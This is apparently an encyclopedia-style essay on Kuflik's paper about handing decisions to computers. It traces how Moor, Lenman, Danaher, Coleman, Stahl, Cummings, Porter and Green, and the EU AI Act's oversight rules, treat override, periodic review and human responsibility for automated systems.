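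Consequentialism has more trouble with a different example. Suppose Maya can spend her evening choosing a present for her mother, or persuading two strangers to choose presents for their own mothers instead of using Gift-Perfect. If all that matters is how many thoughtful presents there are, she should help the strangers. But she seems to have a special reason to think about her own mother. A consequentialist could answer that families do better when people look after their own relatives, or that outcomes should be ranked from Maya's point of view. Kuflik's remarks about leading one's own life suggest this objection to consequentialism, but he offers them tentatively and doesn't develop the objection.

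### Moor and Lenman on what to keep

Moor would let computers make any decision if this best served human goals, except decisions about what those basic goals and their priorities should be. He rejects the rule that computers should never make decisions people want to make for themselves. A computer that decided which shoe someone puts on first would be a pointless intrusion, but if a computer's medical decisions saved many lives, that would outweigh the doctors' wish to decide. Moor also rejects the rule that computers should never do what people do better, because some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth a few more mistakes.

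Kuflik suggests that he and Moor agree about gifts, because Moor warns that computers might "dehumanize" life. But Moor thinks this danger arises mainly when people stop asking whether a computer is competent and why they should use it. Moor's shoe example is closer to Kuflik's point. Moor can object to Gift-Perfect if it makes family life worse, but he has no separate rule that people should choose presents themselves.

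James Lenman goes further than either of them in "On Becoming Redundant or What Computers Shouldn't Do" (2001), which Weckert also reprinted. He imagines machines taking over music, science, conversation and sex, until people stop bothering to have children. Aliens who land in the year 3000 find the machines still composing symphonies, with nobody left to hear them. Lenman argues that even a perfect imitation of conversation would lack something, because the machine has no youthful misadventures to recall and doesn't care about your pay rise.

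Lenman then applies this idea to ordinary work, using the example of an extended family that can now feed itself with less labour. The family could let a few members do all the cooking, or give everyone shorter hours. Lenman prefers shorter hours for everyone, even if they all eat equally well either way, because people respect themselves more when they contribute to what they share. He thinks the same is true of a whole economy. It matters whether everyone has a part in producing the goods that people live on, even if it needn't matter who built a particular car.

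Lenman adds to Kuflik's examples the need to be useful, which doing a crossword doesn't satisfy. But if a machine could cook the family's dinner in a minute, the cooks might feel that they were only being kept busy. Lenman's comparison with a dinner party partly answers this worry. A guest who brings a home-made pudding has contributed something, even if the host could easily have bought one. This answer is much less convincing for surgery, because patients care more about surviving than about whether the surgeon feels needed. Lenman describes the choice as one between convenience and significance, but sometimes using the machine would save someone's life.

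### Handing over tragic choices

People may also do better to give up some decisions because making them is so painful. The legal scholar John Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, considers cases in which two obligations conflict and neither cancels the other. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may choose reasonably and still feel that she has wronged the one who dies. Danaher says people can deny that such a choice is tragic, take responsibility for it or delegate it. Delegating it to another person only moves the distress, whereas present-day machines feel none. He therefore thinks people should sometimes let a machine decide and accept that nobody is responsible for the result.

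Danaher limits this proposal to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to trust. He also warns that too much delegation could weaken people's capacity for moral judgment. Moor would still forbid what Danaher proposes, since a computer that divides a hospital's budget between cancer care and mental health may have to set priorities among basic values.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that hospital managers who let a machine allocate resources are just as responsible for the allocation as if they had made it themselves. Danaher replies with the example of two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field. They can be right to ask him without being responsible for exactly where he draws the line. This seems fair about blame, but the farmers can ask the arbitrator for his reasons. Danaher suggests that it may sometimes be better if a machine's way of weighing values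 stays hidden, which would be hard to defend to the family of a patient who didn't get a ventilator.

A hospital could spare its doctors some of this distress without hiding the reasons for its decisions. Doctors and members of the public could agree on rules for allocating ventilators before an emergency, when they have time to think and don't know whose lives will depend on the rules. A computer could then apply the rules, so the doctor on duty would not have to choose between two patients in front of her. The people who wrote the rules would still have made a tragic choice, but they could explain it to the families.

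## How later writers have used the paper

Kuflik's paper features prominently in the first version of "Computing and Moral Responsibility", which Kari Gwen Coleman wrote for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy in the early 2000s. In the last part, Coleman considers whether people can responsibly give computers the power to make decisions. Coleman lists Kuflik's six senses of "responsible", quotes his Key Issue, and reports his distinction between overriding single decisions and reviewing a computer periodically. Coleman cites page 189 for the Key Issue, but the passage is on page 175 of the journal article, which ends on page 184.

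Coleman cites Kuflik in two other places. In the first, Coleman discusses people's habit of treating responsibility as a question of who must pay for a harm, and credits Kuflik and Nissenbaum with asking instead who should have to answer for it. In the second, Coleman draws on Kuflik, Moor and the philosopher John Ladd for the practical advice that the people who oversee a computer must accept responsibility for the decision to use it and may need to reverse that decision. Coleman doesn't mention Gift-Perfect or the crossword, so the entry covers the duty of oversight but not the activities Kuflik thought people should keep for themselves.

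Coleman writes that Bechtel, Ladd, Moor, Nissenbaum and Kuflik all agree that people cannot responsibly hand over all responsibility to computers. But Ladd was stricter than Kuflik about overrides. He thought computers were better at fast, accurate work over long periods, and people were better at dealing with surprises. He concluded that people must be able to take back control wherever a computer's error might be disastrous. Kuflik was willing to give up this power in rare cases and rely on later review. Airbags suggest that Kuflik was right. A faulty airbag can kill, but it inflates within a few hundredths of a second, so no driver could approve or veto it. Regulators can still study crash reports and order a recall.

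Coleman also describes H. S. Thompson's argument that computers should not act as judges unless they could recognise that they share in our humanity, because otherwise they would lack compassion. Reviewing a computer's verdicts every year would not answer this objection. The objection is closer to Kuflik's point about presents, since it concerns who judges as well as how good the judgments are.

In 2012 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replaced Coleman's entry with a new one by Merel Noorman, who revised it in 2023. The new entry omits the six senses and the Key Issue. Noorman cites Kuflik once, along with Deborah Johnson and Sven Nyholm, as a critic of the idea that computers can have the capacities that make people moral agents. This is only partly right, because Kuflik left open whether later computers could be moral agents.

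Noorman's bibliography also ends Kuflik's title with "Irresponsible Abdication of Authority?" instead of "Autonomy?", which obscures his main distinction between transferring authority and abdicating autonomy.

Weckert included the paper in his 2007 anthology, in a part called "What Computers Should not Do". He explains in his introduction that he included only one chapter on intellectual property to leave more space for less-discussed subjects, including this one. He presents Kuflik and Lenman as more doubtful than Moor about replacing people with computers, and notes that Lenman's worry about a life with no point resembles Kuflik's example of the gift.

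Weckert's summary overstates Kuflik's view of oversight. He writes that for Kuflik, people should "always be in the position to override these decisions", which is nearly the maxim that Moor called dubious. The power Kuflik considered indispensable was periodic review.

### Similar arguments that do not cite Kuflik

Several later writers on computers and responsibility reached conclusions like Kuflik's without citing him, so the resemblance is not evidence that he influenced them.

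Stahl's *Responsible computers?* (2006), published in the same journal as Kuflik's paper, starts from the view that people hold one another responsible to bring about better behaviour, mainly through the threat of punishment. Computers don't meet the usual conditions for responsibility, since they have no intentions and cannot fear punishment. But some systems are so large that nobody can trace a harm to particular people. Stahl proposes that society could then attach penalties to the system itself, which he calls "quasi-responsibility". His example is the planning software that runs much of a multinational company. A court could "sentence" such a system to death by banning its use. Stahl accepts that the penalty would really fall on people, such as the company's shareholders and the software's developers.

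Stahl and Kuflik agree that people may take a system out of service before they have settled who was to blame. They differ over what it means to hold someone responsible, which for Kuflik involves an exchange of reasons and for Stahl requires only something people can usefully penalize. On either view, the hospital in the insulin example could switch off the dosing program. But the patient would still want someone to explain what had happened, and calling the program quasi-responsible wouldn't give her an explanation. The label might be more useful to a court that needs to act against a system when it can't identify a person at fault.

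Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, was more worried about how computers affect their users' sense of responsibility. Cummings, an engineer who studied military systems, argued that a screen can become a "moral buffer" that lets people feel distant from the harm they cause. The same might happen in hospitals that use APACHE, a program for judging when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors only to consult it, but if it is usually right, busy doctors may start to treat its recommendation as the default and feel that the computer decided to turn off the life support. Kuflik had seen the same danger in programs meant only to give advice.

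Cummings also gives evidence that overrides often fail. In an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, 39 of 40 participants followed incorrect advice from a computer, although they had contrary information and could have checked it. During the Iraq war, operators of American Patriot missiles had ten seconds to veto the computer's choice of target. The missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

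These cases cast doubt on Kuflik's expectation that serious malfunctions would be "painfully obvious", like a plane heading into a mountain. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. They thought it was descending towards them when it was climbing away. According to Cummings, their display did not show how fast the airliner's altitude was changing, so they had to work this out from separate readings during a battle.

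Kuflik suggested that a pilot who doubts the computer should ask other people what they can see. Their opinion is much less useful if they also defer to the computer. The crews of two warships near the *Vincennes* correctly identified the aircraft as civilian but did not challenge the ship. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their captains assumed that the *Vincennes* had information they lacked because of its sophisticated combat system.

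Another experiment by Skitka's team offers some support for Kuflik. Participants who had to justify their strategies and results in a flight simulator followed the computer's bad advice less often and missed fewer problems that it had failed to report. So Kuflik's demand that people be ready to justify their deference may also make them better at deciding when to defer.

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, asks who should answer for a harm that nobody foresaw, a question Kuflik left open. Porter imagines a care home where robots help residents stand up. The robots adjust to each resident's preferences. A resident, Tom, expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a noisy lawnmower is running outside. The robot pulls too hard and injures his shoulders and wrists.

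Nobody at the home controlled the robot at that moment or knew what it was about to do. Porter argues that the harm is still attributable to the people who decided to delegate the task, including those who put the robot to work in the home and those who designed it, set its limits and approved it. They also deserve blame if they were negligent, or if the robot's purpose did not justify the risk to residents.

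Kuflik and Porter both hold people accountable for the decision to delegate, even if those people no longer control what follows. Porter says more about who they are, and Kuflik about what they must do afterwards. If the robot had already hurt two other residents, Kuflik would ask who had been reviewing its work and why it was still in use.

### Reversible delegation and the EU AI Act

The idea that people should be able to take back authority they hand over has also entered public policy. In 2018, "AI4People", by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-authors, proposed a set of ethical principles for AI. Under its principle of autonomy, people should keep the power to decide which decisions to make themselves. They may delegate a decision for a strong enough reason, such as getting better results, but should always be able to reverse the delegation.

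The principle is very close to Kuflik's view, but by itself it requires only that people be able to take a decision back. Kuflik also expects them to check from time to time whether they should. A bank could satisfy the principle by keeping the power to cancel a lending program, even if nobody ever looked at which applicants the program rejected.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and policing. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, they must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, a safeguard similar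 to Kuflik's two-code override for aircraft.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly concerns oversight while a system is running, which Kuflik thought was easier to do without than longer-term checking. The Act covers longer-term checking elsewhere, for example by requiring providers to monitor their systems after selling them.

The Act originally applied Article 14 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, and to those built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

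Some writers think people can control a system without watching it. Nathan Wood argued in 2025 that limits set in advance can preserve control of a system that nobody supervises while it runs. Noorman describes a related account by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who had earlier written about epistemic enslavement. On their account, people have "meaningful human control" if the system, including the people and organisations around it, responds to the relevant human reasons, and if the outcome can be traced to at least one person who understood enough to answer for it. The reasons can be those of a designer or policymaker, so the operator need not be in control at every moment.

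The wrong kind of training can break the connection with human reasons. Suppose a farmer wants an alarm that goes off for wolves but not for huskies. If its makers trained it only on pictures of wolves in snow and huskies in towns, it may have learned to recognise snow. It would then ignore a wolf that came into town, even though it was working as they built it.

Kuflik could agree that limits can sometimes replace an override, as a hardware limit on radiation doses might, but he would still want someone to review the limits. Suppose a warehouse lets its robots run unattended at night because it assumes the building is empty. The robots' limits are adequate until the company starts a night shift. Someone then has to notice that the building is no longer empty at night, even though the robots haven't changed.

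### Are people any good at oversight?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that require human oversight in "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022). He found that the policies gave people tasks that the evidence suggests they cannot do well. He also thought the policies could make matters worse, because officials may feel safe adopting a faulty algorithm if a person is supposed to catch its mistakes.

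The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the public tends to blame the nearest operator, even one who had little control over the system. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Kuflik's idea of oversight responsibility gives some protection against such blame, since a person with no power to intervene doesn't have that responsibility.

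Green's objection is strongest against case-by-case override, where someone has to judge a single decision, often quickly and with the computer's answer in front of them. Periodic review is easier because reviewers have more time and can see patterns that no single case would reveal, as with the doctor who prescribes slightly too much. Suppose a program that decides benefit claims used to get 2% wrong and now gets 4% wrong. An official who handles 50 claims would expect two mistakes instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. A reviewer with 10,000 claims would expect 400 instead of 200, which is very unlikely to be chance.

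But the reviewer has to find the mistakes first. Someone the program wrongly refuses may never appeal, and the refusal will then look correct. So an agency would need to reinvestigate a random sample of claims without showing the investigators what the program had decided.

Green's worry about false reassurance also applies to periodic review. A committee that meets once a year and always renews the program's authority can make a bad system look respectable, especially if its members chose the system. Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before they adopt it. Kuflik could accept the first two requirements, because he thought people must be able to justify their deference. If a trial showed that reviewers could not tell a good version of the program from a bad one, the agency would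 have no good reason to trust their approval.
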